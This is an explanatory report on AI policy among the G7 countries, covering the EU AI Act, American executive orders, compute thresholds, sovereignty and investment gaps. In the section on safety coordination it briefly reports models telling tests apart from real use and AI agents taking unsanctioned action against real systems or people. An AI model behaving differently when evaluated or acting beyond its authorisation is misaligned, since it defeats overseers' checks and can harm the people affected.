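# AI leadership among the G7: American dominance, allied regulation and investment, and coordination on safety

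## The G7, its AI industries and what the dispute is about

The Group of Seven (G7) is an informal partnership of wealthy democracies: the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, France, Germany and Italy. The European Union also takes part. G7 leaders first made joint commitments on artificial intelligence (AI) in 2018, and their stated aims overlap a good deal. They want AI to raise productivity, and they want to understand the dangers of the strongest systems. But they disagree over who should lead the technology and by what rules.

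The G7 members disagree about AI largely because American companies develop nearly all of the group's strongest models, and the American government means to keep it that way. Its allies buy from these companies, worry about doing so and write rules for them, to degrees that vary by country. *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift* (Mark Scott, 2026) describes three policy announcements that show these differences. On 2 June 2026 the White House issued an order on the security risks of advanced models that placed no mandatory rules on their developers. On 3 June the European Commission proposed support for European-owned chip factories and cloud computing, to reduce reliance on American suppliers. On 4 June Canada published a strategy of public investment and alliances with like-minded countries.

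### How the G7 works

Six countries founded the group in 1975, after an oil shock, and Canada joined a year later. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G7 Do?*, the seven produced about 45 percent of world output in 2025. The presidents of the European Council and the European Commission represent the EU, which joins the discussions but never chairs them. The chair rotates each year in a fixed order, and the country that holds it sets the priorities and hosts the summit. France holds it in 2026 and the United States in 2027. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada and the G7* describes a group with no treaty or permanent secretariat that works by consensus, so in practice any member can keep a sentence out of a joint text.

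The G7 also cannot make anyone carry out what the text contains. Nancy Scott, in *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*, counted 332 summit commitments on digital technology, 70 of them from 2025, and described them as politically binding. A government that ignores one may be embarrassed, but it will not be taken to court. In 2025 and 2026 the leaders failed to produce a general communiqué and instead published separate statements on single subjects.

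Unlike promises made at G7 summits, EU law is binding on France, Germany and Italy. The EU's AI Act is a regulation, a type of law that takes effect in every member state without further national legislation and that people can invoke in ordinary courts, as *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) explains. The Act also applies to companies outside the EU whose systems affect people inside it, including many in California.

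### Frontier models, training compute and the AI stack

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, but this definition is hard to put into law. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) collects competing definitions and finds no consensus. Some are based on what a model can do, some add the potential for severe harm, and some use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Training compute appeals to legislators because a company can calculate it before anyone tests the model.

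Even so, the thresholds differ. The EU AI Act places extra duties on "general-purpose AI models", which can do many different tasks, if they pose "systemic risk", the potential for large-scale harm. The Act presumes such risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) uses the Act's threshold as one of its own tests for whether a model is at the frontier. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶, ten times as high. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore have the extra duties in the EU but no frontier duties in California.

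The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours, or about ten billion chip-seconds, for the main training of its V3 model, released in December 2024. At an assumed 300 trillion useful operations a second per chip, that is roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, under a third of the European threshold and about 3 percent of the Californian one. Yet DeepSeek built a strong reasoning model, R1, by training V3 further. Such later gains are the main weakness of compute as a measure of danger, and the weakness is growing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

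A model is only one part of the AI service a customer buys. The service also needs chips, data centres and applications, which together with the model make up the AI stack. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists American companies at every layer of the stack, with Nvidia and AMD designing chips, Amazon, Microsoft and Google renting out computing power, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind building models.

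In June 2026, Anthropic suspended its two most advanced models for every customer after an American order barred non-Americans from using them, as Chan reported in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). A similar order could immediately stop a hospital in Lyon from using a San Francisco company's model to draft its discharge letters. Even if the patient records never left France, the company would be subject to American law, and French law could not keep the service running.

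AI sovereignty is a country's ability to use and run AI without another government or a foreign company being able to cut it off. Governments use the term broadly. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) distinguishes a "harder" version, in which every layer of the stack is domestic, from a "softer" one, in which a government accepts foreign suppliers but tries to keep some leverage over them. Cost alone puts the harder version out of reach for most countries. The softer version can create false confidence, because the supplier can still cut off access.

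Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, reach the same verdict on self-sufficiency by going through the layers: minerals, energy, chips and networks each have choke points in different countries, so almost nobody can own the lot. They recommend "managed interdependence", which means mapping the dependencies, spreading purchases over several suppliers and insisting on technical standards that make it possible to switch. (Their two think tanks, Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies, both disclose donations from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business or its parent, a fact to keep in mind when reading a case against building one's own.)

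American companies now sell "sovereign" products to meet the demand. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveys what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell under that label. It finds that buyers usually gain more local control over data and computing but still depend on the seller, though in a different way. The hospital in Lyon might get a nearby data centre and still need the same company's permission to run the model inside it.

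### The laws and the companies

The eight participants start from very different positions in both law and industry. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares official instruments as of mid-August 2026, including those of the United States, the EU, Britain and Japan. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* describes Canada's position as of November. The guest list at the G7's 2026 summit in Évian is a serviceable guide to the companies, since it included at least one AI developer from each member country.

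| Participant | Main legal instrument | Leading AI company |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No general federal AI law; executive orders, plus state laws on frontier models | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
| European Union | AI Act, in force since August 2024, with duties phased in | Mistral AI (French) |
| France | EU AI Act | Mistral AI |
| Germany | EU AI Act | Black Forest Labs |
| Italy | EU AI Act | Domyn |
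| Britain | No general AI law; existing regulators apply five common principles | Synthesia; Google DeepMind is also in London, under American ownership |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act of 2025, with no fines for companies | Sakana AI |
| Canada | No general AI law; AI for All strategy of June 2026 | Cohere |

The companies in the last column make different products and do not compete on equal terms. Black Forest Labs makes image generators and Synthesia makes video generators. Mistral and Cohere train general-purpose models, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) places both below California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, based on outside estimates of their training compute. Cohere has also bought Aleph Alpha, a German developer of language models, so one of Germany's few alternatives to American suppliers now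 has a Canadian owner.

The United States and Britain both lack a general AI statute, but California and New York have frontier-model laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and most of the companies that such laws concern are American. Japan has a statute, but it only lets the government request information from private companies and publicise non-compliance. Canada came close to the European approach with a bill that would have imposed duties for high-impact systems, but it died in January 2025 after more than two years before Parliament.

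### Two meanings of leadership

American officials who talk about leading in AI usually mean leading in industry, with the strongest models, the most chips and the largest share of the world's customers. Washington wants other countries to build on American hardware and software, and it offers public financing to help sell them, partly to keep Chinese suppliers out. European officials have often meant writing the rules that everyone ends up following. Tanner and colleagues count both kinds of leadership. They class the EU as a broad leader alongside the United States and China because all three can "export their technology, firms, and rules". The EU would not qualify on frontier models alone. It does so partly through governance, which they treat as a layer of the AI stack, and partly because they count strength in any one member state as strength for the whole EU.

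The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the European kind of leadership the Brussels effect. Companies that want access to the EU's large market must meet its rules. If running two versions of a product costs more than running one, they adopt the strict version everywhere, so European rules shape products even where EU law doesn't apply. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) argues that such compliance shows only that firms manage their costs, and doesn't make Europe's values legitimate. That seems right, but for safety, a company's motive matters less than whether it changes the product.

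Companies may not apply the EU's AI rules outside Europe. Schwab and colleagues set out the argument that it is easier to comply with AI rules in Europe alone than it was with the EU's data-protection law. To obey that law, firms had to rebuild the systems that store and process data, and running a second, laxer system then made no sense. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and write fuller risk assessments for European customers, which is cheap. The contrary argument is that a company that signs the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models will follow it worldwide, because the code's safety measures apply to the model itself and nobody wants to train a separate model for each market.

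Both arguments can hold, for different rules. A rule that requires developers to alter a model can change what users outside Europe get, while the effects of a documentation requirement stay within Europe. If so, European influence is potentially greatest over frontier models, where Washington is also least willing to tolerate it. Anton Leicht, a critic whose case Schwab and colleagues examine, thinks politics will settle the matter, because the EU has repeatedly delayed parts of the Act and enforcement against American developers would be fragile at best.

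*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal proposal written with Australia in mind, borrows a distinction between capacity, the material ability to run AI, and autonomy, the ability to set and enforce the rules for its use. The United States has a great deal of both. A middle power, meaning a state with real resources and influence that is neither the United States nor China, can have formal autonomy that is of little use if its AI supplier withdraws. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) holds that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone, but that several working together might keep a meaningful choice.

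### Four tasks of safety coordination

Governments use "cooperation on AI safety" for at least four kinds of work, and success in one says little about the others.

In practice, the first step is testing, in which specialists give a model dangerous or difficult tasks, such as breaking into a computer network, and record how far it gets. Several governments have set up public bodies, called AI safety institutes, to test advanced models and study their risks. An institute needs access to the model, preferably before release, and the developer decides whether to grant it unless a law requires it. The American order of 2 June 2026 lets federal agencies examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, but only if the developer agrees, as PBS reported in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues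 mapped, only the EU makes evaluation a binding duty for model developers. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly tell tests apart from real use, so an institute may miss a dangerous ability even when it has access to the model.

One government may need to know what another learns about AI risks. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed nineteen occasions, over ten evaluation runs, on which AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Any country running similar agents would want the details quickly. But a precise account of how a model broke into a system is also a set of instructions for doing so, and intelligence agencies guard such information even from allies. At Évian the G7 leaders asked their cyber experts to improve information sharing on frontier models "as appropriate" (*Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient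 growth*, 2026), wording that leaves each government to judge what is appropriate.

Agreeing on standards takes longer. Two institutes can test the same model and reach opposite conclusions because one gave it better tools or more attempts. Common methods would let each rely on the other's results and spare developers from taking seven versions of the same test. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that the leaders endorsed common standards for assessing AI models at Évian. The G7 has also had voluntary principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI since 2023, under the Hiroshima AI Process. Standards only have force when a law, a regulator or a large customer requires them.

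The hardest task is to agree that nobody will train or release a model with certain abilities until certain safeguards exist, or that everyone will slow down so that safety work can keep up, which people in the field call pacing. Existing law provides little basis for such limits. Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions in their sample deal with how people use a system almost four times as often as with what the system can do, so the authorities must wait for someone to misuse it. Whoever is ahead also has the most to give up by accepting a limit. Canada or Italy could sign one and give up little, but without the United States it would bind hardly any of the developers whose models it was meant to restrain.

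## 2017 to 2024: from shared principles to different laws

In their first AI plans, the G7 governments regarded AI mostly as a field of research that needed money and people, and none of them proposed limits on what companies could train or release.

### The first national strategies

Canada was the first G7 country to launch a national AI strategy, in March 2017, with C$125 million in funding. Its universities had done much of the early work on deep learning, the method behind most of today's AI, and employers around the world wanted to hire those researchers. According to *Pan-Canadian AI Strategy* (2025), an entry in the policy database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the government wanted to attract and keep leading academics and train more graduate students. It concentrated the work in three centres, around Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto.

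Japan followed within days. In its 2019 strategy, Japan's Cabinet Office traced its AI policy to March 2017, when a government council drew up a research strategy and a roadmap for industry. The Cabinet Office hoped that AI, along with social reforms, would help a country with an ageing, shrinking population.

The Europeans announced larger sums in 2018. At the end of March, President Emmanuel Macron promised €1.5 billion to make France a major player in the industry, according to Campus France's *Artificial intelligence* (2018). The OECD's *National Strategy on AI* (2025) puts the eventual budget for 2018 to 2022 higher, at €1.85 billion, and lists research institutes, doctoral programmes and a supercomputer among the results. In April, Britain announced a deal with industry worth almost £1 billion, including almost £300 million from companies. The UK government's press release, *Tech sector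 backs British AI industry with multi million pound investment* (2018), began its list of the country's great AI companies with DeepMind, which Google had owned since 2014.

In November 2018, Germany committed to spending about €3 billion on AI by 2025 and hoped that companies would match it. DWIH New York's *Germany Commits €3 Billion to AI* (2018) reported that Chancellor Angela Merkel admitted the country was not yet among the leaders. Italy did not publish its own programme until 2021.

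President Donald Trump's order of February 2019 started from the opposite position. *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2019) describes the United States as already the world leader in AI research and use, so the task was to stay ahead. Trump provided no new money. He told agencies to prioritize AI within their research budgets, and Congress still had to approve the spending. But he had two aims that none of the research plans needed: opening foreign markets to American AI companies and keeping critical technology from adversaries. He also asked for guidance on reducing barriers to the use of AI.

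### Principles that everyone could sign

Three months later, on 22 May 2019, the United States joined its allies in adopting a set of AI principles at the OECD. All 36 member countries and six others adopted the principles, which the OECD (2019) described as the first intergovernmental guidelines on AI. The following month the leaders of the G20, which includes China and Russia, welcomed principles drawn from them.

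The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists five principles for anyone who builds or runs AI: it should benefit people and the planet, respect the rule of law and human rights, be transparent, be secure and safe, and have someone accountable for it. It also asks governments to invest in research, support the data and computing that AI needs, create suitable rules, prepare workers and cooperate internationally. The Recommendation is not legally binding, so no court or regulator can act against a company solely because it departed from the principles, for example by refusing to explain a decision to the person it harmed.

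Still, the principles had some practical use. In November 2023 the OECD revised their definition of an AI system, and EU lawmakers then put a nearly identical one into the AI Act. A 2024 revision of the principles added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.

The G7 found it harder to agree on the Global Partnership on AI, which Canada and France proposed in 2018 as a standing group of experts to advise governments. Every G7 leader except Trump supported it. His administration thought its emphasis on regulation would hold back American innovation. The Next Web's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China's influence* (2020) reported that White House officials feared damage to American technology companies, although the partnership could neither regulate companies nor issue binding recommendations.

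The United States joined the partnership in May 2020. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, gave two reasons in an interview carried in Inquirer Technology's *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* (2020). He said that democracies needed shared principles to set against China's use of AI for surveillance, and that American negotiators had made sure the partnership "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body". The second reason probably mattered more, because the United States had stayed out even after France's digital minister, Cédric O, warned that doing so would help China. The negotiations changed the group's scope so that, in return for American membership, it could publish studies and run projects but had no say over anyone's rules.

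### How the EU built the AI Act

On 21 April 2021 the European Commission proposed a binding law. It borrowed its method from European product safety rules, under which a manufacturer must show that a lift or a toy is safe before selling it, and it sorted AI systems by the danger of their use. The Library of Congress' *European Union* (2021) and eucrim's *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act* set out the tiers in the proposal:

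- A few practices were unacceptable and the law would ban them, such as official scoring of citizens by their social behaviour.
- High-risk systems, including those for critical infrastructure, border control and the courts, could go on sale only if they met detailed requirements. The developer had to manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and make human oversight possible.
- Chatbots and similar systems had to meet minimum duties of transparency, so that people would know they were dealing with a machine.
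- Everything else, such as a spam filter, stayed outside the new rules.

Classifying AI by its use works well for a system with one purpose but badly for a model that can write a poem, screen job applicants and find faults in software, because the model has no particular use to classify. The problem became urgent after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nineteen months after the proposal. If a small German company built a recruitment tool on OpenAI's model, it would carry the legal duties because recruitment was a high-risk use, but it could not inspect the training data or repair a bias inside the model. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put duties directly on the developers of such models.

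France, Germany and Italy objected, arguing in a joint paper in November 2023 that the law should regulate uses of AI and leave the underlying models to codes of conduct, at first without penalties. Developers would publish a standard description of each model and its limits. The three governments said they were protecting innovation, and they had particular companies in mind. Mistral AI in Paris was a few months old, and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg had just announced a large investment from German industry. Both lobbied against the Parliament's version. Cédric O, who had once pressed Washington to join the partnership on AI, by then advised Mistral and owned shares in it. Italy had no comparable developer, and its government seems to have joined more out of a general interest in European industry.

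Their argument had some merit. A legal department that Google could easily afford could be a serious expense for a company of thirty people. But exempting the developers would have left the costs with their customers, many of which were even smaller and knew less about the model. In February 2024, after the negotiations were over, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment, and several members of the Parliament asked whether the campaign for a European champion had really benefited Microsoft.

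The negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023 that kept rules for general-purpose AI models but reserved the heavier duties for models with systemic risk. Macron complained within days that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced. As Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its duties were due to apply later.

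Under Article 51, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a model belongs in the upper group if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes of any model above 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or effects are equivalent. Because the threshold only creates a presumption, the developer of a model above it may try to show that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can move the threshold as the technology changes.

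The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were then making, and that training one cost tens of millions of euros. The compromise therefore spared most European developers the heavier duties, at least at first. Such a threshold soon becomes outdated, because as computing gets cheaper, more models pass it, including some that are no longer near the frontier.

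Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties. Developers of models with systemic risk have additional duties, quoted in *GPAI models*. They must evaluate their models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the Commission. They must also protect their models against theft and intrusion.

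The maximum fine for a banned practice is 7 percent of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher. For breaches by developers of general-purpose models, it is 3 percent or €15 million, again whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion would risk a fine of up to €700 million for a banned practice and €300 million for a breach as a model developer. The EU later delayed and eased parts of the Act, but the thresholds and the two groups of general-purpose models come from the original design.

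### Biden's order of October 2023

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, while the Europeans were still arguing over their law. Congress had passed no general AI statute and showed little sign of doing so. To impose duties on developers, the order used the president's power under the Defense Production Act of 1950 to demand information from companies. The act also lets a president direct parts of industry for national defence.

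The order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a figure no publicly known model had reached. This threshold was a stopgap until the Commerce Department wrote a better definition. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, because officials feared that a much smaller model might help someone design a pathogen. Companies training such models, or planning to, had to tell the government about the training, how they protected the models against theft, and the results of any safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

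The order did not require a licence, set a minimum safety standard or give any official the power to stop a release. A company whose tests showed that its model could help build a weapon would have had to report the result, but nothing in the order would have prevented it from selling the model. The order's legal basis was also weak because a later president could cancel it, as Trump did in January 2025.

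A language model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would be at three times the European compute threshold and 30 percent of the American one.

| | EU AI Act, as first designed | Biden's order |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the model | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Below the threshold |
| First step | Notify the Commission within two weeks | None |
| Safety tests | Required, including adversarial tests | Not required, and no results to report |
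| Serious incidents | Report to the AI Office | No duty |
| Highest fine for a breach | €300 million | None |

The American order also required companies to report any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, which is about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second each. If 40 percent of that capacity did useful work, such a cluster could train the model in about nine days, and the company would have to report the cluster but not the model. With 10,000 chips, training would take about three months, and the company would have to report neither. The comparison is partly hypothetical, because the European duties for these models began in August 2025, seven months after Trump revoked the order.

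### Why the G7 could agree on a code of conduct

On the day Biden signed his order, the G7 leaders published the principles and code of conduct of the Hiroshima AI Process. Japan, which chaired the group that year, had started the work at the Hiroshima summit in May.

The code asks developers of the most advanced systems to take eleven kinds of action. It asks them to test for risks before release and throughout a system's life, watch for misuse after release, and publish what the system can and cannot do. They should also share information about incidents with other companies and governments, protect their models from outsiders and disloyal employees, and label AI-generated content where that is technically possible. The remaining items cover internal risk policies, safety research, work on global problems such as climate and health, technical standards, and the protection of personal data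 and intellectual property.

Much of this, including evaluation, incident reporting and security, resembles what the EU was about to require of developers of models with systemic risk. By late 2023, the G7 governments broadly agreed on how a careful developer should behave but disagreed on whether a public authority should be able to compel that behavior.

Because the code was voluntary, the G7 governments could leave that question open. It contains no compute threshold, regulator or penalty, and lets each jurisdiction apply the principles in its own way. The European Commission could therefore present it as a bridge to the AI Act. Biden's officials had obtained similar voluntary promises from American companies in July and did not need to ask Congress for anything new. Japan's government, which preferred guidance to legislation, could treat the code as a substitute for a law. The same flexibility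 made it hard to know whether anyone was following the code, a problem the OECD later tried to address with a reporting scheme.

### The promises at Bletchley Park and Seoul

Two days after the code came out, Britain opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the risks together and supported a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio, which became the *International AI Safety Report*.

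A smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading developers that the state should take part in testing new models before and after release. This was the most useful result for safety work, because the companies had until then mostly checked their own products. But the agreement was only a statement of intent. It did not specify which models the developers would hand over, how long before release, or what would happen if the testers found something alarming.

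The companies went further at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, Cohere and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised that before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, they would publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Each company would define the point at which a risk became intolerable and explain how it would keep below that point. If it could not, it would not develop or deploy the model.

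The companies had agreed on paper to stop if they reached a limit, which is close to the hardest task in safety coordination. But each company chose its own limit and judged for itself whether it had reached it. A developer with a strict limit might pause while a competitor with a loose one continued, and both would have kept their promises. At Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU acknowledged this gap and agreed to work on common thresholds for severe risks, but they set no penalty for a company that broke its promise.

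### Would European rules spread anyway?

Many European officials hoped that, through the Brussels effect, the AI Act might bind American companies in practice even if they accepted only voluntary commitments at home. Under Anu Bradford's theory, the effect requires a jurisdiction with a large market, the expertise and power to enforce its rules, and a preference for strict ones. The jurisdiction must also regulate something that cannot easily move elsewhere, such as consumers rather than capital, and companies must find it expensive to run two versions. Bradford distinguishes this effect on companies from a second one, in which foreign governments copy the law.

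The EU has a large market for AI and, on paper, prefers strict rules. Its enforcement was unproven in 2024 because the AI Office was new and needed engineers whom private laboratories could pay far more. Whether an AI company needs one version of its product for the whole world depends on the rule, as the debate over documentation and model-level duties showed.

A further doubt is that developers can delay a product's release in the EU. Google opened its Bard chatbot to Americans and Britons in March 2023 but to EU users only in July, after questions from Ireland's privacy regulator. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold from the EU a new model that could handle images, blaming unpredictable regulation. Both disputes were mainly about data protection, so they are imperfect evidence about the AI Act. But they show that a software company can launch elsewhere first, leave the product unchanged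 there and bargain with Brussels over the delay. A car manufacturer with European dealers would find this much more expensive.

Other governments' record of copying was also mixed. Canada's failed bill had a category of high-impact systems. The US state of Colorado passed a law with a similar category in May 2024, and South Korea's parliament did the same in December, but Britain and Japan did not follow.

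Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, offer wider evidence on whether governments' approaches to AI were becoming more alike. They searched 205 countries and territories for strategies that dealt strictly with AI and covered a whole country, and found that 95 countries had one. After excluding documents they could not obtain or that were not in English, they had 74 national strategies, including updated versions, and three regional ones. They read each for its goals, methods and principles, marked every item in their codebook as present or absent, and plotted the totals by year of publication from 2017 to 2025.

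| Element | National strategies that include it, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

Fewer than 30 strategies concentrated on legislation and regulation. This is evidence against the idea that the rest of the world would follow Europe's example, although a strategy is not a law and a government may legislate without announcing it in one. The figures fit the history of the G7 better. Almost all the governments wanted ethical AI and most wanted to lead, but only a minority chose binding rules.

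The method counts a passing mention as much as a chapter, so the totals measure vocabulary more than commitment. Eighteen of the strategies date from 2019 and only three from 2017, so a rise in the yearly totals may reflect the number of strategies published. Faveri and Bhasin acknowledge this problem and do not claim to have found what caused the similarities. They also report that member states' strategies mention human rights as a goal more often than the Commission's does. This result needs particular care because the Commission document is a 2025 plan for investment and industry, and the EU had put its main protections for rights in the AI Act, which a study of strategies leaves out.

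## How large the American lead is and what explains it

Most national AI strategies aim for leadership in the technology, but the United States is the only G7 country to have achieved it. American companies are ahead of those in allied countries by a factor of ten or more in money, models and computing power. Yet European businesses use AI about as much as American ones do. The most popular explanation for the American lead, that European regulation caused it, only partly fits these two facts.

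### Money, models and chips

In the table below, the figures for investment, companies and models come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The shares of computing capacity come from EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute's *AI Competitiveness Tracker* (2026), a European comparison that uses data retrieved in November. Notable models are those that Epoch AI, a research group, selects by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or frequent citation.

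| | Private AI investment, 2025 | Newly funded AI companies, 2025 | Notable models, 2025 | Share of world AI computing capacity, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $285.9 billion | 1,953 | 50 | 72% |
| Britain | $5.9 billion | 172 | 1 | 1.2% |
| France | $4.4 billion | 84 | 1 | Within the EU total |
| Canada | $4.3 billion | 79 | 1 | No separate figure |
| Germany | $3.9 billion | 92 | None listed | Within the EU total |
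| Japan | $1.1 billion | 56 | None listed | 1.6% |
| Italy | Under $1 billion | 38 | None listed | Within the EU total |
| Europe as a whole | $20.9 billion | 639 | 2 | 5.1% (EU only) |

Differences in population explain little of this. Investment per person is roughly $840 in the United States, $100 in Canada and $9 in Japan. In 2025, American investment rose by 160 percent and European investment by 7 percent, so the American total went from between five and six times the European total to almost fourteen times. A few very large deals account for much of the widening gap. OpenAI raised $40 billion in one round, nearly twice what all of Europe's AI companies raised that year.

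These totals assign investment to the country of the company that receives it, not the investor's country. SoftBank, which led OpenAI's round, is Japanese, but its money counts toward the American total. Japan's $1.1 billion therefore shows how little its AI start-ups raised, but it is almost no guide to how much Japanese investors put into AI. The totals also exclude government money and established companies' internal spending.

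*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the biggest American technology companies on course to spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, about 2 percent of American output. By October, the spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta totaled as much as $740 billion, according to Fortune's figures. No company in the other G7 countries spends on anything like this scale. Some of the American money goes abroad. Google, for example, has announced $6.4 billion for cloud infrastructure in Germany between 2026 and 2029.

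Governments have not filled the gap. Stanford HAI found about $20.4 billion in American public contracts and grants for AI between 2013 and 2024, against $1.6 billion in contracts in Britain, $505 million in Germany and $320 million in France. The European figures cover only contracts, so they leave out much public spending, such as the research institutes and doctoral programmes in France's first AI plan. Even after a generous correction, public money would be tiny compared with what American companies spend.

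The count of models has a different problem, which is how it assigns nationality. Stanford HAI assigns a model to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works for an institution based there, and it files Google DeepMind's research under Google. Google had twelve notable models in 2025 and Britain had one, so nearly all of Google DeepMind's London work must be counted as American. Britain would do much better in a count that measured skill, but not in a count of models that its government could keep running against an American owner's wishes. The list also counts a small specialised model and the largest chatbot equally, but a count limited to the top large language models gives the same picture. Just one of those 64 models is European, according to The Straits Times' *Where is Europe's AI boom?* (2026).

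Researchers measure computing capacity by converting different chips into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. The EU has about 3,100 H100 equivalents per million people, and the United States has 58,000. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* finds the same American share, 72 percent, using customs records of where chips have ended up since 2022.

Epoch AI also estimates who owns the chips, and found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent early in 2024. This figure is close to the American share by location only by coincidence. A chip in a Microsoft data centre near Frankfurt is European by location and American by ownership, and could be Japanese by use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on. A French company can rent capacity in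 Virginia, so Europe's 5 percent share does not limit what European developers can do, as long as they can pay and the US government allows it.

Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, similarly distinguish between where a company is headquartered and where its facilities are. Swiss companies hold nine positions in their map of the AI supply chain, while Switzerland hosts one. Vietnamese companies hold one, while Vietnam hosts four. They point out that neither kind of link is enough to give a government control.

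Counting data centres is less useful because most of them store files and run websites. Germany has 529 and China 449, yet China has about twice the AI computing capacity of the entire EU. The EU has 31 percent as much data-centre capacity as the United States, measured by electrical power, but only 7 percent as much AI computing power. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together hold less computing power than a single site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic. They found no large AI site in operation in Italy.

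Europe's share may also be falling. *Compute Forecast*, from the Europe 2031 scenario project, puts it at roughly 5 percent, compared with the 6 to 7 percent that analysts reported for early 2025. The two estimates may use different methods, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

### Europe uses AI about as much as America does

Surveys differ widely on how many businesses use AI. In 2025, 20 percent of EU businesses with at least ten employees used it, up from 7.7 percent in 2021, according to Eurostat figures in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. A survey by the consultancy McKinsey, reproduced by Stanford HAI, put the figure for European organisations at 91 percent.

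Both figures can be right, because Eurostat covers a very large number of small firms, such as a builder with twelve employees, while McKinsey's respondents report on their own organisations and need only know of one department that uses AI. Adoption differs little between Europe and North America when both are measured the same way. McKinsey puts it at 91 percent in Europe and 90 percent in North America, and EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute put business adoption in the EU at 101 percent of the American level.

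National figures differ widely within the EU, with Denmark at 42 percent and Romania at 5.2 percent. Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) singles out a national figure from the Eurostat report for only one G7 member, Italy, which is below the EU average at 16.4 percent.

The United States does surprisingly badly on individual use of generative AI. Stanford HAI ranks it 24th, with 28.3 percent of people using the technology, and GeekWire noted that France was in the top five. This ranking is weak evidence, though, because it depends heavily on how users are counted. The same Stanford report cites a survey in which 56 percent of American adults used generative AI.

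European companies also supply the AI boom. Dutch machinery output in September 2026 was 43 percent higher than a year earlier, thanks to ASML, which makes machines for producing advanced chips. Europe has customers for AI and some of the suppliers, but few companies that train the strongest models or own the computers that run them.

### The Draghi report

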